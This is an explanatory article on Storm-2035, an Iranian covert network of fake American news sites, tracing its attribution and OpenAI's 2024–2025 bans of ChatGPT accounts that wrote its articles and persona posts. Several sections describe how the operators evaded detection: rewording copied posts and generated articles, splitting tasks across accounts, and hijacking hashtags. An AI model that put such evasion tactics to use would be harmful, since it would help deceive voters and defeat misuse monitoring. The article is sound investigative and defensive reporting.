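# Storm-2035: Iran's Fake US News Sites and OpenAI's ChatGPT Bans

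## Storm-2035 and how it became public

Storm-2035 is Microsoft's name for a covert Iranian network that ran websites posing as American news outlets before the November 2024 US presidential election. Some of the sites targeted progressive readers and others targeted conservatives, with articles on the candidates, LGBTQ rights and the war between Israel and Hamas. Microsoft publicly described the network on 9 August 2024 in *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024). A week later, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users had been generating articles for five such sites and comments for fake social media profiles.

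Security researchers call this an influence operation, meaning an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The concealment distinguishes it from open propaganda, such as Iran's English-language broadcasts on Press TV, a state channel that viewers can recognise as Iranian. Companies define the term slightly differently. Microsoft includes any manipulative campaign, online or offline, that tries to shift what an audience thinks or does in the interest of a group or nation. OpenAI uses the term "covert" operations and requires that the people responsible conceal their identity or intentions. The fake news sites meet both definitions.

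### What a "Storm" number means

In April 2023, Microsoft began naming the groups it tracks after weather (Microsoft, 2023). "Sandstorm" is the family name for hacking groups that work for the Iranian state, "Typhoon" for Chinese state groups, and "Blizzard" for Russian ones. "Flood" covers influence operations from any country. An adjective distinguishes groups within a family, as with the Iranian hacking groups Mint Sandstorm and Peach Sandstorm.

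"Storm" followed by four digits is a temporary label that analysts give to a cluster of activity that is new or not yet understood. They keep it until they have high confidence about the actor's origin or identity. Before granting a full name, they want to know the group's infrastructure, tools, targets and motives. They then either give the cluster its own name or merge it into a group that already has one. For some clusters neither happens, and Microsoft warned at the outset that Storm names "may persist indefinitely".

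Microsoft's public table of threat actors still lists Storm-2035 under its number, with Iran as its origin, influence operations as its type, and no alternative name from any other security company. Microsoft has renamed several comparable groups in the table. The Russian Storm-1516, Storm-1679 and Storm-1841 are now Neva Flood, Oka Flood and Volga Flood, and the Chinese Storm-1852 is now Yulong Flood. Microsoft appears settled on Storm-2035's country and kind of activity, but it has not published an identity for the people who ran the sites. The lack of a new name is only weak evidence about the group, because the table is a little untidy and still has a second row for Storm-1516 under its old number.

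An appendix to Microsoft's August 2024 report lists six Iranian actors linked to election interference. It assigns four to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian military force that also runs hacking units, and marks the affiliation of the other two as unknown. Storm-2035 is not on the list.

### Who disclosed what, and when

One of the sites, EvenPolitics, attracted attention well before the network was called Storm-2035. It began publishing in November 2020. According to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's essay *Iranian election interference* (2024), the Election Integrity Partnership was the first to link it to Iran. Mandiant, a security company, wrote about EvenPolitics in 2022 because the site was covering that year's midterm elections, and the platform X took down a set of fake accounts that promoted it. The site kept publishing, at about ten articles a week by Microsoft's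 estimate.

On 9 August 2024, the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks state-backed influence operations, published its third report on the 2024 election. MTAC described Storm-2035 as a network of four websites and named three: EvenPolitics, Nio Thinker and Savannah Time. It said the group belonged to a broader campaign, active since at least 2020, with more than a dozen covert news sites for readers of French, Spanish, Arabic and English. It also found signs that the operators were using AI tools to reword articles from American publications.

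On 16 August, OpenAI announced the ChatGPT bans and said information from Microsoft had helped its investigation. It listed the three sites that Microsoft had named and two more, Teorator and Westland Sun. OpenAI also linked a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account to the operation, and shared what it knew with government, campaigns and other companies.

In early September, *The New York Times* reported on Iran's efforts to influence the election and identified Savannah Time, Nio Thinker and Westland Sun as part of them, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran linked to US election disinformation campaign* (2024). On 6 September the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, published a list of 19 domains that shared technical traces, including all five on OpenAI's list (FDD, 2024). Two of the others also addressed Americans: Afro Majority, which was for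 Black readers, and Not Our War, apparently for veterans. Most of the rest had audiences elsewhere. Herald Alba, for example, promoted Scottish independence. FDD acknowledged that other researchers had already tied several of the sites to Iran, but said that it was the first to identify most of them.

**23 September.** The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, confirmed in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that Iranian actors had used AI to help write social media posts and articles for websites that claimed to be real news outlets. It did not name the sites. The material was in English and Spanish and targeted voters across the political spectrum.

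On 18 October, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems, named the sites in a public notice. FBI and CISA's *Just So You Know* (2024) reproduces one article each from Savannah Time and Westland Sun as examples of fake local news. The caption leaves open whether the Iranian government created the sites itself or used a proxy. An appendix lists six domains that the US government attributes to Iranian influence actors or judges highly likely to be theirs. The list omits Teorator, and the agencies gave no reason. The corresponding list of Russian sites and accounts has more than two hundred entries.

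| Site | Microsoft, 9 August | OpenAI, 16 August | FDD, 6 September | FBI and CISA, 18 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvenPolitics | named | named | named | named |
| Nio Thinker | named | named | named | named |
| Savannah Time | named | named | named | named |
| Westland Sun | – | named | named | named |
| Teorator | – | named | named | – |
| Afro Majority | – | – | named | named |
| Al-sarira (FDD) or Al-saria (FBI and CISA) | – | – | named | named |
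| Other sites | 1, unnamed | – | 12 | – |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 19 | 6 |

The two spellings in the table differ by one letter and probably refer to the same site, misspelled in one of the lists.

The first two disclosures are easy to confuse, and specialists have done so. DFRLab, for example, credits Microsoft with disclosing Teorator, which Microsoft's report does not name. The unnamed fourth site in that report may have been Teorator, Westland Sun or neither, but it cannot have been both, so OpenAI's list must include at least one site that was not among Microsoft's four.

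Each publisher counted something different, so the totals are not evidence that the network grew from four sites to nineteen within a month. Microsoft counted sites that targeted American voters, while OpenAI listed domains connected with the accounts it had banned. FDD followed technical links around the world, and the FBI and CISA listed what the government was prepared to attribute in public. Neither FDD nor the two agencies used the label Storm-2035, so equating all 19 of FDD's sites with Microsoft's network goes further than FDD or Microsoft did.

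### Iran's other activity in 2024, and the Trump campaign hack

Iran had been using fake news outlets for years by then. In August 2018 Meta disclosed that it had removed more than six hundred pages, groups and accounts, including those of a fake media organisation called Liberty Front Press. Two years later an Iranian company, Emennet Pasargad, took a cruder approach, posing as the Proud Boys, a militant right-wing group, to send tens of thousands of threatening emails to registered Democrats. DFRLab argues that stunts like this served Iran better than slowly building an audience, and cost less.

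Both approaches were in use in 2024, along with hacking. Microsoft's *Iran Targeting 2024 US Election* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the August report, describes four examples of Iranian activity, each by a separate group. Storm-2035 ran the news sites. Sefid Flood, which specialises in impersonating activists, had been preparing since late March for operations that might include intimidation. Peach Sandstorm had broken into the account of a county government employee in a swing state, though Microsoft could not tell whether the breach was related to the election.

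Microsoft says the IRGC's intelligence unit runs the fourth group, Mint Sandstorm. In June 2024 the group sent a spear-phishing email, a deceptive message tailored to one target, to a high-ranking official on a presidential campaign. The hackers sent it from a former senior adviser's account, which they had already taken over, and included a link that passed through a domain they controlled. On 13 June the group tried and failed to log in to a former presidential candidate's account.

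Microsoft did not name the campaign. On 10 August, the day after the report, the Trump campaign confirmed that hackers had breached it, and on 19 August ODNI, FBI, and CISA (2024) attributed the breach to Iran. On 27 September, the Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* announced criminal charges against three IRGC employees, Masoud Jalili, Seyyed Ali Aghamiri and Yaser Balaghi. Prosecutors allege that the three stole documents and emails from one campaign, sent some of it to three people they believed were associated with the rival campaign, and offered more to journalists between late July and the end of August. None of the three recipients replied.

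This hack is the best-known Iranian operation of 2024, but nothing in the public evidence connects it to Storm-2035. The evidence points to Mint Sandstorm. DFRLab notes that researchers have linked a domain in the indictment to a group known as Charming Kitten, which Microsoft's table lists as another name for Mint Sandstorm. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention the fake news sites.

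The two groups are easy to confuse because the FBI and CISA described the indictment and the fake news sites in a single paragraph on Iranian influence efforts. They may also share a sponsor. According to Al-Monitor's summary, *The New York Times* reported that Iran's wider effort included hackers and front companies under IRGC control. But a shared sponsor would not be grounds for crediting one group with the other's work.

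### Iran's denials and its reported aims

Iran has denied interfering, each time through its mission to the United Nations. The first denial came on 29 July 2024, before Microsoft's report, after US intelligence officials had accused Tehran of working against Trump. The mission replied that "Iran has no objective or activity aimed at influencing the American elections" and called many of the accusations psychological operations meant to help election campaigns, according to Iran International's *Tehran denies claims of election meddling to undermine Trump's campaign* (2024).

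On 9 August the mission answered Microsoft in an email to the Associated Press, the text of which Swenson (2024) printed in *Iranians are creating fake websites and impersonating activists to create chaos*. Most of the email was about hacking. The mission said that Iran was itself a victim of cyberattacks, that its own capabilities were defensive, and that it had no plans to launch attacks. It ended by calling the election "an internal matter in which Iran does not interfere". The mission did not address the news sites, though this denial covers them by implication. Its third denial, after the agencies' statement of 19 August, was just as general. The mission called the allegations "unsubstantiated and devoid of any standing" (quoted in Al-Monitor) and said Iran had neither the intention nor the motive to interfere.

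A few weeks later, in September, two unnamed Iranians inside the country gave *The New York Times* a different account. They said Tehran was largely unconcerned with who won in November because it expected hostility from Washington under either party. The newspaper itself judged that Iran did want to hurt Trump's campaign. But the operators had also attacked Biden and Harris, which suggested to the reporters a wider goal of stirring up discord among Americans and lowering the standing of American democracy abroad.

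US intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran preferred Vice President Harris, according to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024). In July, ODNI had suggested that Iran's leaders probably wanted to avoid an outcome they thought would raise tensions with the United States, as quoted in The Iran Primer's *Microsoft*, a page from the US Institute of Peace. That motive is easy to believe, because Trump had left the nuclear agreement with Iran in his first term and had ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani.

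The two accounts can both be true, since a government can prefer one candidate and still gain from a quarrel that damages both. The hackers' conduct fits a wish for Trump to lose, since they stole material from his campaign and tried to give it to his opponents. The news sites better fit an effort to stoke the quarrel, because a network that only wanted Harris to win had little reason to run an article mocking her CNN interview, as Savannah Time did. The balance was imperfect, though, since a day earlier the same supposedly conservative site had urged conservatives to reckon with Trump's character.

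Later evidence suggests that Iran's aim was discord. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Iran’s Election Interference Campaigns Against Israel and the United States* concludes that Iran was trying to erode trust in institutions and social cohesion rather than to bring about a particular result. In October 2026, Iranian officials told British media that Tehran was trying to amplify division among American and Israeli voters, according to International Business Times' *Iran Is Attempting To Interfere In U.S. And Israeli Elections* (2026). The officials were talking about that year's elections and did not admit to running the 2024 sites, but their statement is hard to reconcile with the mission's claim that Iran has no motive to interfere.

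## The fake news sites and the evidence tying them to Iran

In August 2024, OpenAI listed five sites that readers would have had little reason to connect. The operators presented one as a general political blog, another as a progressive news site, and two as local outlets in Georgia and Michigan. The fifth carried right-wing conspiracy theories. Some of the evidence that Iranians ran the sites comes from the articles, but most of it comes from how the sites were built and hosted.

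### The five sites

EvenPolitics is the oldest and best documented of the sites. According to *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022), its owner registered the domain on 13 June 2020, about five months before the first articles. DFRLab counted 2,043 articles by 1 October 2024, or about ten a week over almost four years, the same rate Microsoft gave. The operators criticised both parties and promised readers articles "from adept points of view" by writers "who have topped off their proficiency". They asked for donations in bitcoin and seem to have rigged the view counter, which went up by seventeen each time someone opened a page.

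Much of the content in 2022 came from other outlets. DiResta and colleagues traced stories to the Guardian, Newsweek and the Los Angeles Times. Mandiant also found material from Business Insider and The Hill, according to CyberScoop's *Foreign disinformation efforts to interfere in US midterms mostly fizzle*. Within hours of the news that someone had attacked Nancy Pelosi's husband in October 2022, the operators published a story about the alleged attacker.

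EvenPolitics copied articles supporting the women's protests in Iran from American and British opinion pages, and DFRLab found one article on the protests that called for the overthrow of the Islamic Republic. The operators may have wanted to hide a link to Iran, or they may not have read very closely what they were copying. Either way, the site's coverage of Iran is weak evidence of who owned it. Its coverage of Israel is slightly better evidence, because DFRLab found far more criticism of Israel than the rest of the foreign coverage would suggest.

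Nio Thinker began publishing in late October 2023, a few weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel, and at first mainly covered the war. The New York Times' *Iran Emerges as a Top Disinformation Threat in U.S. Presidential Race* (2024) gives its slogan as "your go-to destination for insightful, progressive news". During 2024 the operators turned to the election. Microsoft quotes a long, sarcastic article that called Trump an "opioid-pilled elephant in the MAGA china shop" and a "raving mad litigiosaur". Other articles defended abortion rights and attacked the Biden administration for supporting Israel. DFRLab also noticed that some articles followed the line of Iran's reformist politicians, which is unusual for a site aimed at American liberals.

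Savannah Time claimed to be a "trusted source for conservative news" in Savannah, Georgia, but The New York Times found no obvious connection to the city. The site's articles dealt mostly with Republican politics and LGBTQ issues, particularly gender reassignment. One headline accused Harris of "a dangerous flirtation with Communist-style price controls". The only available start date, July 2024, comes from bne IntelliNews' *OpenAI claims it banned “Iranian influence operations” using its tech* (2024). That date may be unreliable, because the same article describes Savannah Time as a liberal site and says that the accused websites came online only from May 2024, which is wrong by more than three years for EvenPolitics.

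Westland Sun presumably took its name from Westland, a suburb west of Detroit. The New York Times first described its intended readers as Muslims in suburban Detroit. The newspaper's October article, *How Russia, China and Iran are interfering in the presidential election* (Frenkel, Hsu and Myers, 2024), called them Arab Americans. Michigan was a swing state with a large Arab American population, and Max Lesser, an analyst at FDD, told the newspaper that the choice showed a "nuanced understanding" of American politics. That may be generous, since anyone following the American press that year could have picked the same audience. None of the investigations gives a start date or an article count for the site.

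Little is known about Teorator. DFRLab describes it in a single sentence, saying that the site promoted conspiracy theories about rigged elections, fears about immigration, attacks on LGBTQ rights, and the accusation that Democratic politicians were a "fifth column" for Hamas. OpenAI may have published an image of one of Teorator's headlines, "X Censors Trump's Tweets: A Hidden War on Free Speech?" OpenAI's description of the image gives the site's name as "The Creator", which is not on any of the published lists and could be a misreading of Teorator.

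### How Microsoft thought the operators made the articles

By 2024 the copying had become harder to spot, because the operators were apparently using AI tools to reword what they took. Microsoft thought they were also using search engine optimisation (SEO) plug-ins, which help a website rank higher in search results, to produce titles and keywords. The rewording would bring in visitors from search engines and hide the source of the text, so someone who pasted a suspicious sentence into a search engine would no longer find the original.

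Microsoft based this on the web pages' source code and on "indicators in the articles themselves", which it did not describe. Source code is the text that tells a browser what to display. Plug-ins often leave their names or characteristic tags in it, so an analyst can work out which tools a site uses.

Microsoft published little evidence for this claim. It did not name the tools or print a reworded article beside its source, whereas DiResta and colleagues had done so in 2022 with an EvenPolitics story and the Guardian original. SEO plug-ins are weak evidence by themselves because ordinary publishers use them too. Microsoft wrote only that the operators were "likely" using such tools and that they had plagiarised "at least some" of their content. The claim became more plausible a week later, when OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users had been writing articles for the same sites. But writing a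 new article with a chatbot is different from rewording a stolen one, and the operators may have done both.

### What connects the sites to one another

FDD gave three technical reasons for treating its 19 domains as one network.

- The sites shared web hosting servers. This means little on its own, since hosting companies routinely put many unrelated customers on one machine.
- The email addresses that the operators used to create the sites followed common patterns. Unrelated owners would be much less likely to produce these by chance.
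- The pages had links to social media profiles that did not exist. The likeliest explanation is that someone built the sites from one template and never got round to opening the accounts.

The three shared features together are fairly persuasive, but FDD's brief does not list the servers or addresses or show which sites shared which feature, so an outsider could not repeat the analysis from it.

The technical links between the 19 sites matter because some looked much more Iranian than others. After Ayatollah Khamenei praised the protests against Israel on American campuses, Afro Majority called his statement "a profound act of empathy". Not Our War, the site for veterans, accused the United States of secretly developing a weapon to control the weather and so "curb Iran's Geopolitical Supremacy". But DFRLab also found articles on Nio Thinker and Teorator that criticised Hamas, Hezbollah and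 the Iranian government. If the technical links hold, the openly pro-Iranian sites suggest that Iran was behind the others too. Without those links, the case against a site like Teorator would depend mostly on Microsoft's and OpenAI's own data.

FDD is hawkish on Iran. It describes itself as nonpartisan, but Politico called it a "neoconservative think tank". Its brief listing the domains also urged Washington to get the sites taken down or seized, then impose sanctions and bring indictments. FDD's stance on Iran is a good reason to want a second opinion on its technical work.

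A partial one came ten days later in *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a report from the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University. Linvill and Warren started with the three sites Microsoft had named and found that they shared one IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Several other sites at that address, including Not Our War, were built similarly, with the same version of WordPress, a common program for running websites, and the same mix of plug-ins. WordPress has tens of thousands of plug-ins, so a matching set on a shared server suggests that one person or team built the sites. However, the report and FDD's list have only four named domains in common, and Westland Sun and Teorator are not among them.

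These findings connect the sites to one another, while their hosting points towards Iran. DFRLab found that the operators used MonoVM to host them, a company with Iranian links that turns up repeatedly in Iranian influence operations. One of those operations was Enemies of the People, a website that published death threats against American election officials after the 2020 vote. MonoVM presumably has innocent customers too, so this supports the attribution to Iran but doesn't prove it. bne IntelliNews placed one of the servers in Germany, but this is even weaker evidence because an operator can rent a server almost anywhere.

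Technical evidence like this can show that the same people built a group of websites, but not who paid them or chose the subjects, and in Iran those may well be different people. The two unnamed Iranians told The New York Times that the government and the Guards commission projects from technology firms and start-ups, some of which do not fully know what the work is for. A web developer at such a firm would leave the same traces whoever the client was.

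### The Souda Bay story

Linvill and Warren went further by following a single false story. Journalists had reported a theory that Iran was keeping the sites in reserve for narrative laundering, which means passing a made-up story through several outlets to hide its origin. The three sites that Microsoft named showed no sign of this, but Not Our War did in November 2023.

- On 16 November it published "The Souda Bay Whistleblowers", about anonymous American officers at the naval base at Souda Bay in Crete. The officers had supposedly seen the US military help Israel pick targets in Gaza, and had become disillusioned by Israel's disregard for Palestinian lives. Linvill and Warren found no earlier trace of the story and judged it an apparent fabrication.
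- On 19 November a group of X accounts whose owners posed as British began to spread it. They did not link to the article. They used hashtags such as #NSASoudaBayWhistleblowers, which nobody outside the group used, and 35 of the accounts mentioned Souda Bay in at least 238 posts.
- On 20 November a second group of accounts posted links to the article, which was in English, with comments in Persian. The same day IUVM Press, a self-described independent news agency, published the article word for word.
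- Within about a day the story had appeared on sites that claimed to be Indonesian, Nigerian and Italian, and on one called Global Times News 24. None of them named its journalists or carried advertising.

A reader who then looked up the story would have found half a dozen outlets, apparently in several countries, reporting the same thing.

IUVM Press is the important site on this route because of the evidence linking it to Iran. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) showed that websites run by the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) republished Iranian state material as their own. In 2020 the US Justice Department seized ten IUVM domains, which it said were "used by or on behalf of" the IRGC.

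IUVM Press could have copied the article without knowing anyone at Not Our War, since sites like these often copy each other. But this is less likely because dozens of fake accounts were already promoting the obscure article the day before IUVM Press picked it up. Linvill and Warren found a second connection between the British accounts and IUVM. In the summer of 2024, the accounts attacked Israeli athletes at the Paris Olympics with the phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood", which had appeared shortly before on an affiliated IUVM site and almost nowhere else. The starting date is the weakest detail. It seems to come from Not Our War's own date stamp, which an operator can change in WordPress, and the archived copy that Linvill and Warren cite dates from April 2024. Even if the starting date is wrong, the story still spread through the fake accounts and IUVM Press.

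OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes a banned ChatGPT user who produced French texts for Critique Politique, which is on FDD's list, and English articles for IUVM Press. OpenAI concluded that the two operations might be related, "at least on the operator level". That qualification is sensible, because a freelancer could have written for both without any other connection between them.

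### How the attributions compare

In 2022, Mandiant had only low confidence that the accounts promoting EvenPolitics were working "in support of Iranian political interests", according to DiResta and colleagues. Twitter had technical signs that the 37 accounts in that group were in Iran. DiResta and colleagues warned that a skilled operator can fake a location, and that a location in Iran would not prove the state was involved.

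By autumn 2024, most of the wording about the link to Iran was firmer. However, FDD's follow-up memo, *How U.S. Adversaries Undermine the Perception of Election Integrity* (2024), still used "likely" in a passage that Stars and Stripes (2024) quotes. OpenAI's wording became more cautious, changing from "Iranian" in August 2024 to "likely Iran-linked" in *STORM-2035* (2025), which describes a later set of accounts.

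| Who | When | What they judged | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | 2022 | accounts promoting EvenPolitics | "in support of Iranian political interests" (low confidence) |
| Microsoft | August 2024 | four sites | "Iran-run" |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | five sites and the linked social media accounts | "covert Iranian influence operation" |
| Linvill and Warren | September 2024 | fake British accounts on X | "by or on behalf of" the IRGC |
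| FDD | September 2024 | its network of sites | "likely run by Iranian operatives" |
| FBI and CISA | October 2024 | six sites | attributed to Iranian actors or "highly likely" to be theirs |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | later accounts on X | "likely Iran-linked" |

OpenAI did not explain the softer wording, but it seems unlikely to be a retreat, because the 2025 report contains evidence that the first announcement lacked. In August 2024, bne IntelliNews and the Iranian technology site ITAnalyze complained that OpenAI had published no evidence, such as IP addresses, that the users were Iranian. This criticism was fair at the time. In October, OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) added that Meta had matched a linked Instagram account to an Iranian network it already knew. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that the users wrote their prompts in Persian. People outside Iran also speak Persian, but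 few of them would have much reason to pose as Scottish nationalists and also boast about Iran's military power.

The FBI and CISA list six sites but do not say which ones the government attributes to Iranian actors and which it only considers highly likely to be theirs. They also do not name an Iranian organisation. Their list leaves out Not Our War, the site that the Souda Bay evidence depends on.

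Only Linvill and Warren name the IRGC, and their formal judgement is about the British accounts on X. Applying it to Savannah Time or EvenPolitics depends on three more links: a shared server connects the sites to Not Our War, one false story connects Not Our War to IUVM Press, and the US government says IUVM Press is tied to the IRGC. Each inference is reasonable, but each adds uncertainty. Microsoft's August report did not tie Storm-2035 to the IRGC.

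The Guards are still the most likely sponsor. The New York Times reports that their units carry out most of Tehran's covert influence work, so they would be the first guess even without the Souda Bay story. The main alternative is the state broadcaster, IRIB, which Meta has linked to the covert social media campaigns of Liberty Front Press, an earlier fake news outlet.

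## What the operators did with ChatGPT, and the bans

The researchers who traced the sites had to make inferences from published pages and server records, but OpenAI could read what some of the operators typed into ChatGPT while producing articles for the sites and comments for social media.

### The articles and the comments

The articles were in English and typically ran to 700 to 900 words. Most dealt with the United States. One was headlined "Why Kamala Harris Picked Tim Walz as Her Running Mate". Harris had announced her choice on 6 August, ten days before OpenAI announced the bans, so the operators were still following the news shortly before then.

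OpenAI did not publish the prompts behind the articles, so it is unclear whether the operators gave ChatGPT only a subject or asked it to reword American newspaper stories. Microsoft had evidence of rewording, but it referred to "AI-enabled services", which may not mean ChatGPT (quoted in The National's *Iran hackers and cyber groups step up efforts to influence US election*, 2024).

The operators posted the comments in English and Spanish under personas, or invented identities. OpenAI counted a dozen personas on X in August and reported "more than a dozen" in October. The one persona on Instagram posed as a supporter of Scottish independence.

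For some comments, an operator asked ChatGPT to rewrite another social media user's post, then published the result under a persona's name. This method is useful to someone working in a foreign language because the original author has already picked a subject that people are arguing about and got the tone right. The rewording also hides the copying from anyone who searches for identical posts. OpenAI did not publish any originals beside their rewrites, so it is hard to tell how close the copies were.

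The US election was a smaller part of what the operators produced with ChatGPT than news coverage suggested. The main subjects were the war in Gaza, Israel's presence at the Paris Olympics and the US presidential election. Venezuelan politics, the rights of Latinos in the United States and Scottish independence came up less often. OpenAI gave no counts, but two of the three main subjects concern Israel, so the choice of subjects seems to reflect Tehran's general concerns more than a plan to sway US voters. In its October report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI counted four networks with election content that it had disrupted that year. Only one, in Rwanda, wrote solely about an election.

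When the operators did write about the election, they took both sides. OpenAI's two sample posts came from different X accounts. One attacked Harris over immigration and climate change with the hashtag #DumpKamala, and the other warned against Trump's leadership with #DumpTrump. Anyone who came across one of these accounts would have seen an ordinary partisan. Both posts attacked a candidate, which fits the view that Iran mainly wanted discord. But OpenAI chose them as illustrations and did not say how many accounts took each side.

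The operators mixed political content with posts about fashion and beauty. OpenAI suggested that they did this to make the personas look more authentic or to build a following. It showed two posts on inner beauty, one in Spanish with a picture of a woman looking at sunlight and one in English with a picture of a woman facing pink flowers. OpenAI checked the pictures with a tool that recognises images from its image generator, DALL·E 3, and concluded that DALL·E 3 had not made them.

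The hashtag in those posts supports the second explanation. OpenAI's description of the image gives it as #VitalCaplini, which may be a misreading of #YaliCapkini, the tag of a popular Turkish television drama. O'Connor (2026), in *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani*, found that later Storm-2035 accounts added #YaliCapkini to unrelated posts more often than any other tag, apparently to reach people who did not follow them. If the hashtag in the image was #YaliCapkini, the operators were already trying to reach the drama's audience in 2024.

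The operators also made smaller requests of ChatGPT, such as tips on getting more likes, shares and comments. One user asked for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved that Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find the article online.

The request must date from the few days between Microsoft's report and the ban, so at least one operator knew about the exposure and kept using the same ChatGPT account. The intended reader may have been a superior or a client. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to draft a performance review of their own influence operation. An Iranian contractor would have had a similar reason to present being caught as a success, though this is a guess.

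### From Microsoft's report to the bans

OpenAI began its investigation after Microsoft named the sites on 9 August. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, told reporters that the company had used its own detection tools, including some developed since May, according to Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation*. OpenAI did not explain how it traced the websites to particular users. One obvious method is to compare published articles with ChatGPT's output, and OpenAI described a similar comparison in a later case.

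In its October report, OpenAI argued that an AI company sees a stage of the work that others miss. Operators usually turned to its models after acquiring email addresses and social media accounts but before publishing anything. An email provider sees the preparations and X sees the finished post, while OpenAI sees a user's drafts, wherever they end up.

The evidence in this case supports the argument well. Microsoft had described websites, and OpenAI found the same group of users writing for the sites and for accounts on X and Instagram, a connection OpenAI says nobody had made publicly before. Meta removed the Instagram account after linking it to the earlier Iranian network. The X accounts were inactive by the time of OpenAI's announcement, and its October report describes them as suspended.

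OpenAI's case study mistakenly dates Meta's removal of that network to December 2022. Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) lists it as one of three networks removed in December 2021, and OpenAI's October report elsewhere refers to a 2021 campaign. ChatGPT only became available in November 2022, so the operators ran the earlier network without it.

### What OpenAI did not publish

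OpenAI did not say in its August announcement or its October case study how many ChatGPT accounts it banned, when the users started, how many articles and comments they generated, or what share of the five sites' content came from ChatGPT. OpenAI listed the five domains but not the social media accounts, so outsiders could not collect the posts and check its description of them.

OpenAI showed that its users produced some of the sites' articles, but it did not give the share. This is the most serious gap in the announcement, because readers could easily conclude that ChatGPT wrote the sites. EvenPolitics had been publishing for two years before ChatGPT existed, and Nio Thinker for about ten months before the ban. The operators could have written or copied most of that material without ChatGPT.

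### The returns in 2025

OpenAI reported further bans in February and June 2025. The February bans covered five accounts, whose users wrote for different parts of the network. One produced articles for Al-Sarira, and two wrote posts for that site's X account and two others. (OpenAI spells the site's name the same way FDD does, which suggests that the FBI and CISA misspelled it.) A fourth user wrote a few articles for a Spanish-language site, La Linea Roja. The fifth was the one who worked for both Critique Politique and IUVM Press.

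This material was much more openly pro-Iranian than the American sites, and typically pro-Hamas and hostile to Israel and the United States. While Bashar al-Assad's government was collapsing in Syria, the users produced posts that praised him and denied that he was unpopular.

The fifth user also seems to have reworded ChatGPT's articles before publishing them. OpenAI compared the generated and published versions, judged it "highly likely" that the published ones were rewrites, and suggested that the user might have been trying to avoid detection. Ordinary editing could explain some of the changes, but rewording for any reason makes it harder to match a web page to a ChatGPT account.

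By June 2025 the operators were using ChatGPT again, for a narrower task. They asked in Persian for short posts in English or Spanish, usually a dozen at a time on one of a few subjects. The posts appeared on X under personas who claimed to live in the United States, Britain, Ireland or Venezuela. Many of the personas had profile pictures of young women whose faces were hidden behind their phones, and the operators had apparently copied some of the pictures from Pinterest.

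| Reported | ChatGPT accounts banned | What the users wrote | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | number not published | articles in English; comments in English and Spanish | five websites, X, Instagram |
| February 2025 | 5 | articles and posts, some in French and Spanish | four other websites, X |
| June 2025 | number not published | short posts in English and Spanish | X |

The posts still supported Scottish independence, Latino rights and the Palestinians, as they had in 2024. OpenAI also listed new themes, including Irish reunification, with calls for the "expulsion" of the British, and praise for Iran's military and diplomatic strength. The United States and Iran were holding talks that spring, and posts by supposed Latinos claimed in Spanish that Iran had forced Washington to negotiate. Repeated posts on this subject are strange for such a persona, and they point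 to the sponsor more clearly than anything in the 2024 samples. After the election, OpenAI no longer mentioned any personas who supported Trump, and the sample posts about him were all critical.

OpenAI thought the operators were now trying harder to keep their tasks separate, because the ChatGPT users it found were writing only for X. The operators may have learned from August 2024, when mixing tasks had exposed the link between the sites and the social media accounts. But OpenAI would have seen the same thing if they had moved the website work to another company's model or dropped it. The separation was also imperfect. An account that normally posted in English about Scotland published a post in Spanish about Israeli airstrikes in Khan Younis, probably because someone had pasted it into the wrong window.

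### What ChatGPT added

The operators of the network that Meta removed in 2021 did much the same work without a chatbot. According to Meta's *December 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), they ran eight Facebook accounts and 126 Instagram accounts, mostly posing as people in England and Scotland. They posted in English in favour of Scottish independence and against the British government, and also posted about football and hobbies to make the personas more believable. Some of the profile pictures probably came from an older kind of AI image generator.

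The fake locals, the Scottish theme and the harmless filler were all in use before ChatGPT, but the operators lacked reliable English. The Instagram network's operators sometimes misspelled their own hashtags, and the introduction on EvenPolitics was in clumsy English. A chatbot removes most errors like these. It also lets Persian speakers publish in Spanish as well as English, and it rewords copied text in seconds.

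Before chatbots, the operators needed staff with good English. Meta traced the 2021 network to individuals in Iran, some of whom had a background in teaching English as a foreign language. Some of the users OpenAI banned in early 2025 had mostly been asking ChatGPT to help design materials for teaching English and Spanish. They could be the same people, or just members of the same profession, an obvious place to find people who can write in English. In either case, language teachers were still doing the work, and ChatGPT was helping them with both their teaching and the influence operation.

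There is little sign that ChatGPT made the operators more productive. At 800 words an article, EvenPolitics usually published about 8,000 words a week, which one full-time writer could produce even without copying. The British personas that Linvill and Warren studied on X started posting in late 2021. Their output grew as the operators added accounts during 2022, then stayed fairly steady until it jumped in October 2023, when the war in Gaza began. If ChatGPT had made a large difference to this group, the jump should have come earlier. The timing is only suggestive, because Linvill and Warren did not establish whether the group used ChatGPT.

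OpenAI reached a similar view of its cases in general, saying in October 2024 that operators had experimented with its models but that it had found no "meaningful breakthroughs" in their ability to build viral audiences. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison with 2021 supports it for Storm-2035. The most likely benefit was cheaper and cleaner text for people who already had websites, personas and subjects.

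### What a ban can achieve

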